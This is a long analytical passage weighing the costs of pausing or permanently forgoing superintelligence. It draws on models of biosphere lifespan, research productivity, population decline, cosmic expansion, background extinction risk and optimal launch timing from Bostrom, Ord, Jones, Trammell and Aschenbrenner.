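Genetically enhanced people wouldn't count as superintelligence, because they aren't AI. But if the main worry about superintelligence is that ordinary people couldn't understand or control it, people far cleverer than anyone alive today might raise some of the same worry.

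A ban's effect on humanity's potential depends heavily on what it forbids. Most of the alternatives would remain if it covered only single systems that surpass people at nearly everything, but a ban on anything as powerful as such a system would leave humanity with ordinary science, limited software and perhaps somewhat smarter scientists.

### How long people would have

Ordinary science may be enough to fulfil humanity's potential if people can pursue it for long enough. Parfit and Bostrom's estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years now seems slightly low, at least for plants. As the Sun brightens and the Earth warms, rain should react faster with rocks, removing carbon dioxide from the air. Plants will then die from either too little carbon dioxide or too much heat.

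Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model to estimate how long plants could survive on Earth. If rocks absorb carbon dioxide quickly, its level falls to 10 parts per million, the usual limit for plants such as maize, in 1.35 billion years. Some hardier plants might last 1.84 billion years. If rocks absorb it slowly, the Earth becomes too hot for most land plants in 1.68 billion years and for all of them in 1.87 billion.

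Those results are close to the 1.6 to 1.86 billion years that Graham and colleagues estimated in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024). Reactions between seawater and rocks on the ocean floor could shorten that lifespan, but *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) still finds that it is likely to exceed a billion years.

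People might have less time than plants. The heat limits in these studies are global average temperatures of 50°C and 65°C, compared with about 15°C today, and outdoor farming would become impossible in most places long before the average reached either limit. But Haqq-Misra and Wolf note that technology could extend the life of the biosphere, and people would have hundreds of millions of years to work out how to shade the planet.

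Natural disasters set a much earlier deadline. Bostrom thinks they are extremely unlikely to kill everyone within a century, but a small risk adds up over time. If the risk of extinction were one in a million each year, people without defences would have about a 99% chance of lasting ten thousand years, a 37% chance of lasting a million and practically no chance of lasting a billion. They would need good defences within perhaps a few hundred thousand years, which is a long time compared with the roughly four hundred years that modern science has existed.

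Bostrom argues that the longer the period one considers, the less likely humanity is to stay near its present level of technology throughout. It will probably either advance towards technological maturity or collapse. If humanity gave up superintelligence and survived for a million years, people would probably no longer live as they do now.

### Whether research could stall

Having a long time for research is of little use if research stops producing anything. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured research productivity by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers needed to sustain it. It found that in the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not risen. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

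They found similar declines in particular fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of new drugs per researcher halved every 20 years. The improvement in survival per clinical trial halved every 10 years for heart disease and every 7 for breast cancer. But medicine's record looks better on some other measures. When they counted scientific publications on all cancers instead of trials, productivity was falling at a rate that would take 116 years to halve it.

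If the national trend continued for 200 years, the United States would need more than 40,000 times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate, which is impossible unless most of them are machines. Without AI researchers, steady exponential growth probably has to end, though discovery could continue.

Economists also disagree about what has become harder. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of American firms over 45 years. Firms were getting more patents for each unit of research, and patents were associated with higher productivity about as strongly as before, but the growth that patents didn't explain had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead.

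This would be encouraging for a world without superintelligence, because better laws and markets might restore growth if scientists are still as inventive as ever. But patents vary in how much discovery they represent, and firms might be getting more of them by patenting smaller advances.

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short post on an online forum, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them. Growth has accelerated over most of history, and the post treats the slowdown of the last fifty years as an aberration. This pattern is hard to rely on because the population was also growing, and it may not keep growing.

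### A steady population and a shrinking one

Charles Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) models how a shrinking population affects economic growth. In his model, people have ideas as they work, ideas raise everyone's income, and each improvement makes the next one harder. The parameter β measures how quickly improvements get harder. If the population stays constant, doubling what people know makes further progress eight times slower when β is 3 and four times slower when β is 2.

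If the population is constant, his equations imply that after t years income per person has risen by a factor of

(1 + βgt)^(1/β)

where g is the growth rate at the start, which he sets at 1% a year. Income never stops rising, but it rises more and more slowly. If the population falls instead, the flow of ideas dries up and income approaches a ceiling. The table uses the two combinations of values that Jones takes from the evidence on research productivity.

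| Population | Time | Income compared with today, β = 3 | Income compared with today, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1,000 years | 3.1 times | 4.6 times |
| Constant | 1 million years | 31 times | 141 times |
| Constant | 1 billion years | 311 times | 4,472 times |
| Falling by 1% a year | Eventually | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |

Average world income has risen roughly fifteenfold since 1800. Even with β at 3, a steady population would keep getting richer and eventually exceed that proportional gain, but the next doubling or two could take centuries.

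The model doesn't predict which inventions those gains would include. A cure for ageing might come early or never, whatever happened to income. An equation fitted to less than a century of data also isn't a reliable guide to the next billion years. The model still helps test the claim that falling research productivity proves people can't get much further unaided, because it includes that fall and progress continues anyway.

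A shrinking population is much more serious. If it falls by 1% a year, income ends up only 60% to 90% higher than today, compared with 170% higher if ideas did not get harder to find. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. Extinction would be worse than stagnation, and a population of eight billion shrinking at that rate would be down to its last person in about 2,300 years.

This could plausibly happen. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to remain stable. In the 2019 United Nations figures that Jones uses, the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. He also finds that a society can respond too late. Once the population has shrunk enough relative to what people already know, additional children would contribute so little new knowledge that the population would keep declining even under the best policy in his model.

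Knowledge can also disappear. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that the small, isolated population of Tasmania lost technologies over thousands of years. Jones leaves forgetting out of his model, but he observes that if knowledge decayed at a steady rate, living standards in a shrinking population would fall rather than level off.

Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he describes several ways the population might avoid a lasting decline. Medicine might reduce deaths so far that the population grows despite low fertility. Groups that have many children might come to make up most of the population. A group of a million people that grew by 2% a year would outnumber today's world population within about 450 years, so a decline lasting thousands of years would require every such group to change its habits.

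AI is another of his ways out, because it could produce the ideas that the missing people would have had. It wouldn't need to be superintelligent, since software as good as an ordinary researcher could keep discovery going on a planet with few people. A ban that also covered AI of roughly human ability would remove that possibility, and would be much more dangerous to humanity's potential if the population shrank for centuries.

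### What AI already contributes

AI already does original research. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI model's results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. They judge at least three of the results to be worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Each took the equivalent of about three hours' use of the most expensive version of ChatGPT and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

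The following month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had gone unproven for 167 years. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

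In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder calls the leading AI systems superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. They don't surpass people in most other kinds of thinking, so people can get at least one important kind of superhuman help without building superintelligence.

AI's help has limits even in mathematics. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and reported 372 results, so the model made no reported progress on roughly nine out of ten. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One is a faster method for a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the improvement is so slight that he didn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. He had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them.

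Mathematicians may take a while to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Forshaw wrote in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) that mathematicians were still trying to make sense of the proof two weeks after the announcement.

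Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without running a physical experiment. Medicine is slower because drugs have to be tested in patients. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for predicting the shapes of proteins, but knowing a protein's shape is only one step towards a drug. A trial published in 2025 tested rentosertib, a lung drug that a company had discovered and designed with AI. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. The trial had only 71 patients, so larger ones must follow, and AI can't shorten the time that patients' lungs take to respond.

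These achievements are encouraging for people who would forgo superintelligence, but they don't show that AI short of it could cure ageing or settle the galaxy. They may not even show what AI could do under a ban. OpenAI's and Anthropic's mathematical results came from some of the most capable general systems anyone has built, not from narrow tools. A system that can find a new proof on its own may also be good at improving AI, which would make it illegal under the precursor rule in Sanders and Casar's bill. A stricter ban would leave people with less capable AI than they have now.

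When a model solves in three hours a problem that has defeated mathematicians for decades, that shows AI is faster, but not that people need AI for such discoveries. The mathematicians might still have solved it in another hundred or thousand years. If the shortest possible proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to millions of lines, that would be better evidence that some discoveries are out of reach for unaided people. But a first proof is often much longer than necessary, and nobody yet knows whether a person could find a shorter one.

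## What a delay costs compared with never building

If people could eventually achieve without superintelligence everything they could achieve with it, never building it would amount to a long delay. On the impersonal view, even a very long delay would lose a tiny share of what the future could hold, while never reaching those achievements would lose nearly all of it. A pause certainly delays them and may also prevent them permanently.

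### Lives lost each second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates that more than 10^13 lives are lost in each second of delay. He divides the 10^23 biological people the Virgo Supercluster could hold by the roughly 3 × 10^9 seconds in a century, which is about the length of a life. The same calculation with 10^38 minds running on computers gives his larger figure of about 10^29 lives per second.

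These losses are small compared with the total. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster could support people for just one billion years, or ten million centuries, there would be 10^30 biological lives. A one-second delay loses about one in 3 × 10^16 of those lives. Replacing biological people with minds on computers multiplies both the loss and the total by 10^15, so the share lost stays the same.

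The value of safety comes from the same total. Let P be the chance that humanity succeeds in settling the supercluster, Δ the amount by which waiting raises that chance, T the number of years the supercluster stays usable, and D the length of the delay. Waiting is better if

(P + Δ)(T − D) > P × T

which means that D must be less than TΔ/(P + Δ). If T is a billion years, raising the chance of success from 99% to 100% is worth a delay of ten million years. Raising it from 50% to 51% is worth almost 20 million, because a percentage point is a larger proportional improvement when success is less likely. Bostrom's figure of more than ten million years is therefore a cautious one, and if the galaxies stayed usable for ten billion years, every delay in this paragraph would be ten times as long.

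A reader can check both of Bostrom's figures by counting lives. One percent of 10^30 lives is 10^28. A delay of ten million years loses 100,000 centuries with 10^23 lives in each, which is also 10^28.

By the same arithmetic, reducing the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would justify waiting ten thousand years. Many people would find that absurd, since hundreds of generations would go without whatever superintelligence could have given them. This implication is a good reason to doubt that the impersonal view covers everything that matters. But people usually propose pauses of years or decades, hoping to reduce the risk by whole percentage points.

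### Galaxies slipping out of reach

Delay also shrinks the part of the universe that humanity could ever reach, because space is expanding. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the loss at about one part in five billion each year. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains where the figure comes from.

Space is expanding between groups of galaxies, and the expansion is accelerating. Even a ship that left today at the speed of light could never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year each year. The reachable region is a sphere, and its volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the fraction of volume lost each year is three times the fraction of radius lost. This is 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. The sphere contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them become unreachable each year.

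| Delay before setting out | Share of today's reachable galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | Only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group |

These percentages are nearly the same for slower ships, down to about 2% of the speed of light, but the total amount of matter within reach depends heavily on speed. Ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much, so Ord thinks a year spent making ships even very slightly faster would be worthwhile.

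A small improvement in safety can outweigh the loss from delay. Waiting a year would lose three galaxies, but if it made success one millionth more likely, the expected gain would be about 20,000 galaxies.

Stars also burn fuel while nobody is using their light, but this loss may be small, because stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight. Dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7% of the matter's mass into light. If future engineers could do this, the starlight wasted during a delay would be insignificant. They might prefer to wait before using much of their energy, since computers could in theory do far more with it once the universe had cooled, though other researchers have questioned that idea.

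Ord bases his figures on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy driving the universe's expansion has a constant density. If the expansion were not accelerating, there might be no limit to how many galaxies people could reach. If it accelerated much faster, it would eventually tear apart even atoms, which would give people more reason to hurry. Present measurements are consistent with the standard model but don't rule out these alternatives.

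A ten-year pause in AI might also delay space settlement by much less than ten years if designing a reliable starship took centuries of testing that could begin during the pause.

### Value as the area under a curve

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives a general way to compare a delay with a permanent loss. It plots the value humanity achieves each year against time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, which equals the curve's average height multiplied by its length.

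This method works only if value adds up over time, as total and critical-level utilitarians believe. It doesn't work if extra lives matter less when many people have already lived, because the value of a century would then depend on how many people came before it.

A delay slides the rest of the curve to the right. Suppose humanity's end has a fixed date. A delay of d years then adds d years at the present height, v0, and removes d years at the final height, vf, so its cost is approximately

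(vf − v0) × d

This formula doesn't include the length of the future. Never building superintelligence could instead lower the curve for the entire future, and the longer that future lasts, the greater the loss would be.

Suppose humanity achieves one unit of value a year now, and superintelligence would soon raise this to 100 units a year for the rest of history. Without superintelligence, it would stay at one unit a year.

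| | Future of a million years | Future of a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| Value if superintelligence succeeds soon | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Cost of a ten-year delay | 990 | 990 |
| Cost of never building it | 99 million | 99 billion |
| Cost of extinction now | 100 million | 100 billion |

Never building superintelligence is nearly as bad as extinction in this example because the curve stays flat without it. If people could reach the same height by other means after ten thousand years, never building it would lose only about 1% of the million-year future and 0.001% of the billion-year one. People who disagree about whether humanity needs superintelligence therefore disagree about whether a permanent ban would lower the curve or only shift it later.

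How much a short delay would lose depends on how value grows over time. If value grew by 2% a year until the end of history, a ten-year delay would make every later year about 18% less valuable, and an accelerationist could use this to argue that speed matters as much as safety. But growth at that rate would multiply value by about 10^86 in ten thousand years, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Ord doubts that value could keep growing exponentially for that long. He suggests it might instead grow with the cube of time if it depends on the resources people reach by spreading through space. A ten-year delay to a billion years of such growth would lose only about four parts in 100 million of the total value.

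### If progress also brings the end closer

All these costs depend on the assumption that the end of humanity has a fixed date. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord considers what happens if faster progress also brings that date forward.

If the Sun or an asteroid ends human history, making all progress happen a year sooner replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, which may be much better. But if history ends because people invent something that kills them all, that invention also comes a year sooner, so they lose a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer.

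Economists often miss this problem because they model progress as continuing forever, so they never have to count a year lost at the end. Ord argues that we can't tell from the past benefits of progress whether speeding it up is good unless we also know something about how humanity will end. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad.

We may not need to know very much. Let q be the probability that the end has a fixed date. Getting a year ahead then gains vf − v0 with probability q, and loses v0 otherwise. It is worthwhile on average if

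q × vf > v0

If the final years are ten times as good as present ones, q only has to be above 10%. Ord considers this a promising way to defend progress.

The same formula applies to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it kills everyone at launch, and that otherwise humanity lasts until some fixed date. Launching a year later without making it any safer gives people one more ordinary year if it is going to kill them, and replaces one excellent year with an ordinary one if it isn't. With q, the chance of survival, at 80%, the later launch is better only if life after a successful launch is less than 1.25 times as valuable as life now. So on the impersonal view, a pause is worthwhile only if it makes superintelligence safer, though a tiny improvement would be enough.

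Progress might also shorten a dangerous period. Bostrom summarises a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection from them. Faster growth can improve the chance of long-run survival in this model, even if it makes the near future more dangerous. In that situation, a general slowdown would do much more harm than the lost time alone. It might still make sense to slow the most dangerous technologies while speeding up defences, which Ord calls differential progress.

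Ord also separates the claim that faster progress is good from the claim that progress is better than stasis, and his argument doesn't directly undermine the second. A person can think humanity should develop superintelligence slowly and still regard never developing it as a terrible loss. Without it, humanity might remain at an early stage of its development.

### When a pause is worth the risk that it never ends

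If a pause could make superintelligence safer but might also become permanent, people have to weigh one chance of losing the future against another. Let p be the risk that superintelligence destroys humanity if people build it now, p′ the risk if they build it after a pause, and s the probability that the pause never ends. If extinction and permanent forgoing are both worth nothing, pausing is better when

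(1 − s)(1 − p′) > 1 − p

or, rearranged, when

s < (p − p′)/(1 − p′)

If p is 20% and p′ is 10%, this gives the limit of about 11% mentioned earlier. In 100 possible worlds, building now succeeds in 80, and building after a pause would succeed in 90 if the pause always ended. Pausing therefore succeeds at least as often as building now if pauses that never end eliminate no more than ten of those 90 successes, or about 11%.

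| Risk now | Highest s if the pause cuts the risk by a tenth | By half | By nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33% | 47% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% | 89% |

If a pause would halve the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, someone who thinks that outcome is almost certain without a pause should accept it, even if it will probably never end. But for someone who puts the risk at 5%, even a 3% chance that the pause becomes permanent is enough reason to reject it.

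On the impersonal view, whether a pause ends matters much more than how long it lasts. By Bostrom's billion-year figure, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of humanity's potential. A one-in-a-million chance that the pause never ends carries an expected loss about a hundred times as large. How likely a pause is to become permanent is a separate question.

Leaving out the chance that a pause becomes permanent can make pausing look better than it is. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a post on LessWrong, gives superintelligence a 50% chance of going well if it arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if people wait until 2100. It subtracts 1% of the value of success for the harm done by the 66-year wait. This favors the case against pausing, since on Bostrom's figures the delay itself would lose less than a ten-millionth of that value. It concludes that no reasonable choice of numbers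 would make pausing the wrong decision, but its calculation assumes the pause ends. With the same numbers, pausing is worse than not pausing if the pause has more than about a 28% chance of becoming permanent.

### Changing the assumptions

A commenter on that post objected that civilisation might collapse permanently if it never gained greater intelligence. The author expected the world to keep improving until 2100 and invited readers to put in their own numbers.

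Background risk during the pause multiplies the chance of success after it by (1 − b)^t, as before, where b is the yearly risk and t is the length of the pause in years. If b is 0.1%, a fifty-year pause lowers the highest acceptable s from 11% to 6.6%. A pause longer than about 118 years is worse than not pausing, even if it is certain to end, because the background risk outweighs the gain in safety. These figures assume that successful superintelligence would remove the background risk.

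The other assumption is that permanent forgoing is worth nothing. If it is worth a share u of a successful future with superintelligence, pausing is better when

(1 − s)(1 − p′) + s × u > 1 − p

If u is 50%, a pause that never ends loses only half of what success would have been worth, and the highest acceptable s rises to 25%. If u is above 80%, pausing forever is better than building superintelligence now with a 20% risk.

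| Risk falls from 20% to 10%, and the calculation includes | Highest acceptable s |
|---|---|
| Neither background risk nor any value in permanent forgoing | 11% |
| Background risk of 0.1% a year for 10 years | 10% |
| The same risk for 50 years | 6.6% |
| The same risk for 100 years | 1.8% |
| Permanent forgoing worth 10% of success | 12.5% |
| Permanent forgoing worth 50% | 25% |
| Permanent forgoing worth 70% | 50% |
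| 50 years of background risk, and permanent forgoing worth 50% | 15% |

If humanity gave up superintelligence and the background risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year forever, people would last only about a thousand more years on average. Someone who judges a future by the number of lives in it couldn't then say that this one was worth half as much as a billion years of space settlement. To say that, they would need to expect the background risk to fall or have some other reason to value the shorter future highly.

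The result also depends on how much a failure would be worth. The same commenter disputed that a universe full of machines pursuing strange goals, such as making paperclips, would be worth nothing. If it were worth half as much as success, building now would be worth 90% of success on average, and building after the pause 95%. The highest acceptable s would fall to about 5%, because there would be less to gain from safety. People who want human beings to survive have good reason to reject that valuation.

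Even without a pause, there may be some chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, and only the chance that a pause adds to this should count against it. If the chance without a pause were 5%, a policy of building at the first opportunity would succeed only 76% of the time, and the highest acceptable s would rise to about 16%.

A ban could last longer than any society has so far without being permanent. If people lifted it after a million years, humanity would have lost about 0.1% of its future on Bostrom's billion-year figure and 0.02% of the galaxies on Ord's. On the impersonal view, that would be a small loss as long as civilisation survived the delay and could still build superintelligence afterwards.

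Governments can also reconsider a pause each year instead of choosing its length in advance. Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with the rule of launching advanced AI when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background risk. If never building advanced AI is worth nothing, the background risk must also include the yearly chance that the pause becomes permanent.

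For example, if another year of research would raise the chance of success from 80% to 81%, the proportional gain would be 1.25%. With a background risk of 0.1%, people should continue the pause unless the extra year adds more than about a 1.15% chance that it never ends. Later, the chance of success might be 90% and rising by only 0.1 percentage points a year. The proportional gain would then be about 0.11%, and people should end the pause if another year adds more than about a 0.01% chance that it never ends.

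## How dangerous the wait would be

How long a pause is worth continuing depends heavily on the background risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, humanity would probably survive a century without superintelligence, but at 1% its chance would be only about 37%.

### Natural and human-made dangers

Natural causes contribute very little to this risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. The estimate is based on very long records of natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have typically lasted. Humanity's own survival also suggests that the risk is low, because at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 our species would have had only about a two-in-a-billion chance of lasting its first 200,000 years. The record of other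 species is useful because only a species that survived can make this argument about itself.

Human-made dangers have no comparable record. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving that long if they carried an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and a 45% chance if the risk were 1%. Survival so far is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, and people have to rely on judgement to estimate the risk.

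In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He rated AI the largest risk, at 1 in 10. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. His total for all dangers was 1 in 6. If the risks are independent, the chance of a catastrophe from something other than AI is about 7%. About half of that comes from dangers not listed here, including ones nobody has foreseen. Ord warned readers that he was only trying to get the order of magnitude right, as *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out.

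*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament among experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median expert gave humanity a 6% chance of going extinct by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. These figures include extinction caused by AI, so they overstate the risk in a world that never builds superintelligence.

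| Estimate | What it covers | Average risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Extinction from natural causes | Below 0.00012% |
| Median superforecaster | Extinction from any cause, including AI | 0.013% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from causes other than AI | 0.08% |
| Median expert | Extinction from any cause, including AI | 0.08% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a current risk of about 0.1% a year to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change. That risk is at the high end of the estimates in this table, and a risk of 1% a year would be more than ten times any of them.

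The risk also changes over time. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the danger from climate change was falling, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had increased the danger of nuclear war. The picture for pandemics was mixed, because COVID-19 exposed weak institutions but led to better vaccines.

Existing AI may raise some of these risks, and a ban only on superintelligence would leave it in use. A system that can explain laboratory methods might help someone without expert training make a pathogen. The AI systems that broke into companies' computers in 2026 were not superintelligent, and similar systems might attack electricity grids or the computers that control nuclear weapons. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that armies already use AI to identify targets and steer drones. AI can also help defenders by detecting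 outbreaks or finding software flaws before attackers do, so its overall effect is uncertain. Bostrom expects the background risk to rise, mainly because of powerful technologies other than AI.

### The best time to launch

Binder's model gives an exact launch date if safety research reduces the transition risk at a steady rate r. If b is the yearly background risk and p0 the transition risk today, the chance of surviving a wait of t years and then launching successfully is

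P(t) = e^(−bt) × (1 − p0e^(−rt))

This is highest when the transition risk has fallen to b/(b + r), which takes

t* = (1/r) ln[p0(b + r)/b]

years. The table uses an initial transition risk of 20% that falls by 10% of its current level each year, so r is about 0.105. Launching at once would give an 80% chance of success.

| Background risk per year | Best wait | Transition risk at launch | Chance of success |
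|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 years | 0.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |
| 2.6% or more | None | 20% | 80% |

For people now alive, the best wait in Bostrom's model is about eight months, because their ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year replaces the background risk. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival doesn't count those deaths, so they can wait for decades.

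A growing background risk would shorten the wait. If it started at 0.1% and rose by 5% of its current level each year, the best wait would be about 20 years instead of 29. Slower safety research could lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on the background risk. If research removed only 1% of the transition risk each year and the background risk stayed at 0.1%, the best wait would be 79 years, and the chance of success would still be only 84%. With a background risk of 1%, it would be best to launch immediately, because research would be too slow to make up for the danger of waiting.

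A government that fears for its own survival may be less willing to wait. If it thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it will want to launch advanced AI once the transition risk falls to 8.7%, even if the risk to humanity as a whole is only 0.1% a year and everyone else would be better off waiting until the transition risk was below 1%.

In this model, never launching is the worst choice as long as the background risk stays above some fixed level, however low. Without a launch, humanity would be certain to die out eventually, so even a launch that was 99% likely to fail would be better. But that conclusion depends on giving no value to the time before extinction. At a risk of 0.01% a year, humanity would survive another 10,000 years on average, and many people would refuse to give that up for a 1% chance of something better. The model also assumes that a successful launch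 makes humanity safe forever.

### Growing out of danger

The background risk might fall without superintelligence if people became richer and spent more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this idea from Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of a dangerous period. In the simplest version of their theory, the risk each year depends only on the level of technology. If technology stopped advancing at a level that let people destroy themselves, they would eventually do so. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to the conditions of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If they repeated the century often enough, one repetition would presumably end in catastrophe.

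Faster progress shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. This improves humanity's chance of surviving if more advanced technology eventually brings the risk close to zero. If the risk never falls that low, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster does no harm.

The fuller version explains why the risk might fall. A government decides how much consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for pandemic detection. When people are poor, extra consumption is valuable to them, so they accept more danger. As they grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

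In the paper's main example, technology improves by 2% a year, and the risk that humanity destroys itself starts at about 0.1% a year. That risk begins to fall after roughly 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of never destroying itself. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

With the values in the example, humanity can avoid eventual catastrophe only if technology keeps growing faster than the fifth power of time. In the growth model from *The End of Economic Growth?*, a constant population without AI researchers would improve technology only as fast as the square root or cube root of time. Together, the two models imply that such a population would eventually destroy itself, even as it kept getting richer. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of their values to make the illustration clear, so the fifth power isn't a forecast.

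In the original draft, Aschenbrenner warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future, but acknowledged that growth might not save anyone if the danger rose quickly with the size of the economy and safety research had sharply diminishing returns. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of that draft, objected that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. During the Cold War, for example, the United States built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads while it was the richest country in the world.

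This research is a reason not to halt technology in general, but it gives less support to building superintelligence quickly. Much of the danger from superintelligence would come from launching it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that when risk comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them, stopping completely is safest and speeding up has an uncertain effect. They also consider only an even acceleration of all technologies, and say that differential progress may do more to reduce the risk from pandemics.

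Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that growth reduces risk in their model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so anyone who thinks, as Andreessen seems to, that AI should never face heavy restrictions can't rely on their results. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Humanity might be able to reach that rate with safer technologies, unless forgoing superintelligence slowed innovation too much.

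### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer. In his first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep the gains.

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should start running the AI. As they grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. They should stop when it is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss from another year's risk then equals the gain.

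When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a parameter called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink so fast that well-being has an upper limit.

With γ at 1, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would have about a one-in-three chance of dying. With γ at 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk of dying. With γ at 3, they should stop after 2.4 years. If the AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they shouldn't run it at all, because the cost is 12% of a year's consumption and the gain is still only 10%.

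Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures in his first model, so his second model calculates the highest risk worth taking. In this model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may also halve.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
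|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

Caring more about the distant future widens this difference. When Jones gives later years more weight and sets γ at 3, infinite consumption alone justifies only a 0.9% risk of extinction, but halving the death rate as well raises that to 91%. If people don't discount the future at all and AI doesn't lengthen their lives, no risk of extinction is worth taking, because they would be risking an endless future for a limited gain.

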